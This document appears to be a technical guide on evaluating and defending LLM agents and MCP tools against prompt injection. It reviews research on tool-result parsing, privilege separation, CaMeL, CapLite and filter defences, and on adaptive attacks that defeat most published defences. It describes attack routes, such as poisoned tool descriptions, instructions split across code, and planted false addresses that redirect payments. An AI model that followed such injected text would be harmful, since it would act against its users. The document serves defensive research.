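Attack success rates are hard to compare when they are based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported 89% for its own method of attacking chatbots and 31% for a rival. The paper's method was allowed 392 responses per request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the rival was allowed one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better. For the same reason, VeriGrey's rates, which count goals reached at least once in up to 100 runs, can't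 be compared with those of the 2026 competition, which counted individual attempts.

### What a report must state

| Information | What a reader needs it for |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings, with any filters or substitute models | A new model may choose other tools or refuse other requests |
| Versions of the tools, the agent software and the protocol | An update can add or remove a check, or change how errors appear |
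| Budget: attempts, time and tokens for each goal | More attempts raise the chance of at least one success |
| Repeats, and the number of distinct cases | Near-copies make a test look larger than it is |
| What the attacker knew, and whether it could adapt | Both make an attack easier |
| The success rule, who or what applied it, and its known error rates | Two rules can give different verdicts on the same run |

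The report should also give the total used to calculate each percentage and identify any runs left out. SSCBench shows why the total has to match the claim.

A description of the attacker's knowledge should state which system the attacks were written for. NIST found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor. When testers wrote new attacks for the upgraded model, the success rate rose sharply.

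Testers should keep the full record of each run as well as the verdict. Chen could correct 4,320 verdicts without running the agents again because the saved records included every tool call. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data wasn't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

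## Fixing what the tests find and testing the fixes

Once a test has confirmed a fault, the right repair depends on where the fault lies. For example, a stricter check in a file-reading tool can stop the tool from opening files outside its workspace, but it won't stop an agent from emailing a permitted file to a stranger.

| Repair | Fault it suits | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
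| Validation inside the tool | The tool mishandles a hostile argument | The check applies to every call, whichever model or program sent it | Wrong values that pass the check, and hostile ones its author overlooked |
| Narrower types and enumerations | A parameter accepts more than the tool needs | Only permitted values get through, if some code enforces the schema | A wrong choice among the permitted values |
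| Fewer permissions | The agent or tool can do more than its job requires | The removed action is impossible, even through a fault nobody has found | Misuse of the remaining permissions |
| Separation of untrusted data from decisions | A stranger's text steers the agent | Outside text can't add actions to the agent's plan | False values, and hostile text inside an action the user wanted |

Validation works best when it doesn't depend on recognising bad input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SQL injection, which developers solved with parameterized queries. These fix the structure of a database query before the program inserts the user's value, so the database can't execute the value as a command. Text sent to a language model has no equivalent protection.

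### How maintainers repaired 53 vulnerabilities

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi et al., July 2026) examined 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers, 35 from the National Vulnerability Database and 18 from public GitHub issues. Forty-three of the vulnerabilities were taint-style, and 27 of those were command injection.

Maintainers repaired 41 of the 53. They rewrote the code more securely in 19 cases, sanitized the input in 17, removed the feature in three and isolated the tool's environment in two. The average repair changed about 204 lines of code across three files, which suggests that many repairs involved more than adding a single check, although a few large rewrites could account for much of that average.

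Four of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable. One repair to Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain formatted text, fell short. Its tool originally checked only that the web address wasn't empty. The maintainer then restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that the new check had inherited the weaknesses of an upstream project. Replaying the original hostile input is therefore not enough to test a repair, and the tester should also try other values of the same kind.

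Maintainers repaired 33 of the 53 vulnerabilities as a high priority and another eight more slowly, but four of these repairs failed. They replied to nine reports without fixing the flaw and ignored three, so 16 flaws (30%) were still exploitable. Repairs came an average of 37 days after the first public report. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when data collection ended, so their full exposure will be longer.

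### Adding warnings to tool descriptions

Because code repairs are slow, Shi and colleagues also tried to protect flawed tools without changing their code. Their system, SpellSmith, estimates from a tool's definition which parameters could be dangerous. It then adds warnings about them to the tool's description, along with rules about which calls to refuse. Before each call, it prompts the model to reconsider the user's request, the tool and the arguments, a step called reflection.

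They tested this on GPT-4o with 792 malicious requests built around the real vulnerabilities. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Text added to the description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| A general warning | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| A warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| A warning about the risk SpellSmith identified | 6.7% | 0.04% |

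The guidance clearly reduced unsafe calls, but a warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as one about the right flaw. Reflection alone reduced unsafe calls more than any of the warnings did.

The results don't show how many legitimate calls GPT-4o also refused, because the evaluation contains no harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. Shi and colleagues present SpellSmith as an alternative to code repairs, but a program that calls the server directly doesn't have to follow a description. The warnings make more sense as a stopgap while an operator waits for a repair.

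### Passing on only the fields the agent needs

Other defences try to keep hostile text from reaching the model that makes the decisions. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, start from the observation that tools often return more than an agent needs. An agent that wants an email address may also receive a phone number, a description and comments, and the free text gives an attacker room for an injection. Their defence, published in January, works as follows:

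1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the model states what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. An age, for example, should be between 0 and 120.
2. After the tool returns, the model extracts only that data and passes it to the agent.
3. Some tasks need a long text, such as an email to summarise. A separate module shows the text to the model and watches whether it triggers a tool call. If it does, the module has the model remove the passage responsible.

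The table gives results on AgentDojo for the most effective of three standard attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after adding the defence | Successful attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 48.5% | 26.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% → 28.9% | 22.2% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% → 45.4% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

The protection is strong against these attacks, but the loss of usefulness is severe. Much of that loss comes from step 3. With parsing alone, Qwen3 32B completed 63.9% of tasks, though more attacks got through. The paper's average attack rates are also misleadingly low. They count the condition without an attack as a zero, which makes each average a quarter lower than it would be over the three attacks alone.

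The defence offers no guarantee, since the model that extracts the data has to read the hostile text. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't stop a false value in the right format. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and an attacker has planted a false email address for the doctor. The address is in a valid format, so it passes, and the payment goes to the attacker.

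### Types that cannot hold an instruction

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gets a firmer guarantee by dividing the work between two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and a privileged agent, which never reads that text, chooses all the actions. The quarantined agent may pass the privileged agent only integers, decimals, booleans and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance.

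A single value such as 7 or "true" can't carry an instruction, because an instruction needs some free-form text. A long list of numbers could encode a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists. But the attacker may still influence which number or choice the privileged agent receives, and that value can be wrong even though it fits the schema, like the false flight dates in SSCBench.

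Their shopping agent is designed to limit the damage. The quarantined agent scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is, and the privileged agent uses the median of each score. If five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8, and it stays at 8 if an attacker changes any one score to 0. But an attacker who writes three of the five reviews can set the median to any score.

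| Agent | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

Each experiment used a single fixed attack, which would normally be weak evidence, but the zero attack success rates here follow from the design, provided the software enforces the types.

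How much performance an agent loses depends on how much its task needs the original words. A meeting time fits easily into a list of options, so the meeting agent lost none. A bug report explains in prose what went wrong, and the bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes when it received only categories, file numbers and line numbers. A hostile report could still send it to the wrong part of the code. Developers also have to run at least two agents and choose the fields for each task, and choosing them took considerable testing in the bug-fixing case.

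The meeting agent still copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar without reading it, so another agent that later reads the calendar would need its own protection.

### Fixing the plan before reading any data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent handle ordinary text while still separating control from data:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes a program containing the tool calls.
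2. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.
3. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, a quarantined model without access to tools does so.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a security policy and blocks forbidden calls.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that emails calendar data to someone called John. Fixing the agent's plan in advance keeps an injection in the calendar from adding another action, but the injection can still change what the email says.

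The policy checks in step 4 address some of these remaining attacks. In reruns of CaMeL reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model with the checks off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Separation of this kind doesn't help much when the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, because the user has let the document determine the action. CaMeL's developers exclude a case of this kind from their threat model.

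According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL uses 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on a typical task as an undefended agent.

CaMeL loses much more usefulness on weaker models. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested it on 15 open models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. They compared it with their own system, CapLite, and with Progent, which restricts permissions using rules the model writes about which calls a request justifies.

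| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stayed secure, but small models often couldn't write a working program, and one failed to do so in 68% of runs. Progent's rules let hundreds of attacks through and wrongly blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make under attack.

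*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the program before it sees any output. Only 234 of the 1,856 MCP tools that Shi and colleagues examined declared an output schema, so most operators would have to write many of these schemas themselves.

CapLite uses fixed rules instead of asking the model to write security rules. It applies them to the tool schemas to identify the arguments that decide whom or what a call affects, such as recipients, amounts and web addresses. The agent commits to its changes before reading any tool output, and each of these arguments must match a value in the user's request. In the Doctor John case, CapLite would ask the user to confirm the address instead of trusting the contact entry.

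With CapLite, outside text can still influence dates, the wording of messages and the agent's final answer. CapLite also trusts the tool definitions, so it doesn't protect against tool poisoning. Under attack, the agent using CapLite had a task completion rate 21 percentage points lower than the undefended agent, mainly because small models plan badly when they can't adjust their changes to what they read.

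### Eight defences on small open models

Redesigning an agent takes a lot of work, so developers may prefer to add a filter or check to an existing one. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) tested eight such defences in January on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the 172 test requests needed one call to the right tool. Three attacks were designed to make the model call a planted function instead.

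One attack put the instruction in the user's message. It succeeded at least 56% of the time on three models and never on Granite 3.3 8B. Another poisoned the tool descriptions and succeeded between 12% and 95% of the time. The last split the instruction between the tool descriptions and the tools' source code, which the models could also read. It worked well only on Qwen3 8B, where it succeeded 74% of the time.

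| Defence | Best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite each description from the tool's code | Stopped both attacks through tools | Gave no protection against the user's message |
| Add a secret mark to each genuine tool's name | Spotted every call to the planted function | Rejected half of Llama 3.2 3B's correct calls |
| Disguise the names in the tools' code | Halved the split attack's success on Qwen3 8B | Made poisoned descriptions more effective on two models |
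| Choose the tool whose text best matches the request | Cut the split attack on Qwen3 8B to 1% | Raised the success of poisoned descriptions on Granite 3.3 8B from 51% to 99% |
| Screen the user's message with a model | Caught every attack there, with no false alarms | Caught no attacks through tools |
| Screen the tools with a model | Caught every poisoned tool | Raised false alarms in 22% of clean cases |
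| Compare the call with the request | Caught at least 95% of successful attacks through the user's message | Raised false alarms in 11% to 13% of clean cases |
| Compare the list of tools with the request | Caught every attack through the user's message | Raised false alarms in 47% of clean cases |

Dolcetti and colleagues judged the defences not ready for real use because none covered all three attacks and several of the model-based detectors raised too many false alarms. Even a 12% false-alarm rate is a serious problem for an agent. If the alarms were independent, an agent making ten correct calls would set off at least one about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72).

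This verdict may be too harsh for larger systems, because the models tested and the model behind the detectors were all small. A stronger detector might raise fewer false alarms, but it would still have gaps in coverage. For example, a filter that reads only the user's message can't detect a poisoned tool.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Dolcetti et al. and Yu et al. both used attacks with fixed wording, which understate the risk from an attacker who can adapt. An attacker who knows how a defence works can look for input that its designers didn't expect.

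In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacks a lot of computing power, so their rates show that the defences can fail, not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

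Checks in ordinary code seem to hold up better than defences that rely on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures while trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's code checked each response before the user received it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. But code can recognise a known secret more easily than a wrong recipient or a harmful file edit.

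Evidence about defences that control an agent's actions is still limited. Narisetty and colleagues note that most of the main results for systems like CaMeL and Progent come from fixed attacks. In their own test with a small model, Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The tailored attack did worse than the standard ones, which suggests that it was weak, and they treat the result as a single small data point. Xu and colleagues wrote two attacks against the design of CapLite, their own defence, and neither succeeded in a total of 272 runs, but an outside team would have more reason to try hard to break it.

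Whoever writes the attacks should receive a description of the defence and be able to revise attacks that fail. If the defence comes with a guarantee, the tester should also check the assumptions behind the guarantee, for example by confirming that the software rejects a string where only a number is allowed.

### Reporting faults privately

A tester who finds a flaw in someone else's tool should normally tell the maintainer privately before publishing it. In the MCP repair study, repairs came an average of 37 days after the first public report, so attackers could often read about a flaw weeks before users had a fix.

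To reproduce the fault, the maintainer needs the input, the observed effect and the version details that any test report should give. If the fault is in a shared library, the library's maintainers need the report too, because fixing one server would leave the others that use the library exposed.

A disclosure deadline prevents an unresponsive maintainer from keeping users uninformed indefinitely. Padilla's 90 days seems reasonable because it is more than twice the average repair time in the MCP study. Operators can still remove the tool or reduce its permissions if the deadline passes without a repair. The tester should check any repair before publishing the details, because about one in ten repairs in that study failed.

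### Retesting after a change

A repair that works today may stop working after an update to something else, and different updates call for different tests.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | Tests through the agent, and tests of any defence that relies on the model |
| A tool definition | Tests of which tool the agent chooses and what arguments it sends, and of whether the client notices the change |
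| The tool's code | Direct tests, including inputs that triggered earlier faults |
| A library or protocol version | Schema tests, earlier faults, and the test software's own way of recognising errors |

A defence that relies on the model can weaken when a better model replaces the old one. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, no attacks got past Progent on the smallest Gemma 4 model, but 12.7% did on the 12-billion-parameter version. The larger model followed injected instructions more readily, and the rules it wrote for Progent didn't make up for this.

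Retesting is practical only if the tests are easy to repeat. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) combines three workflows (email, documents and cryptocurrency) with three types of attack and 12 attack templates to make 108 tests. Running each test in two forms, three times per form, gives 648 runs per model. A program checks the record of tool calls and the final state of the data, so the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent reports. Pitfall Lab also records each tool's description, schema and safeguards, so a developer can compare versions after an update.

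Hao and Tan deliberately built common mistakes into their servers, and attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs on four older OpenAI models. Because of those deliberate mistakes, this rate isn't an estimate for real servers. They then hardened the servers with lists of permitted destinations, input checks and better logs, adding an average of 27 lines of code. A code scan found 29 problems before the changes and none afterwards, but attacks on the running servers still succeeded.

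| Workflow | Attack success before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Email | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% |

With 36 runs per workflow, the increase for documents could be chance. The cryptocurrency result is harder to dismiss, since half the attacks still worked on a server that had passed the scan. Hao and Tan's own check of the servers' descriptions, schemas and safeguards also gave a different result from the scan, with 27 problems reported before hardening and 16 afterwards.

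A retest should also confirm that the tool still does its job, because a tool that rejects every call would pass any security test. In one of Hao and Tan's experiments, an image contained a message destination chosen by the attacker. The original server sent the message there in all five runs. The hardened server also sent a message in all five runs, but never to that destination, so the fix blocked the attack without disabling the feature.
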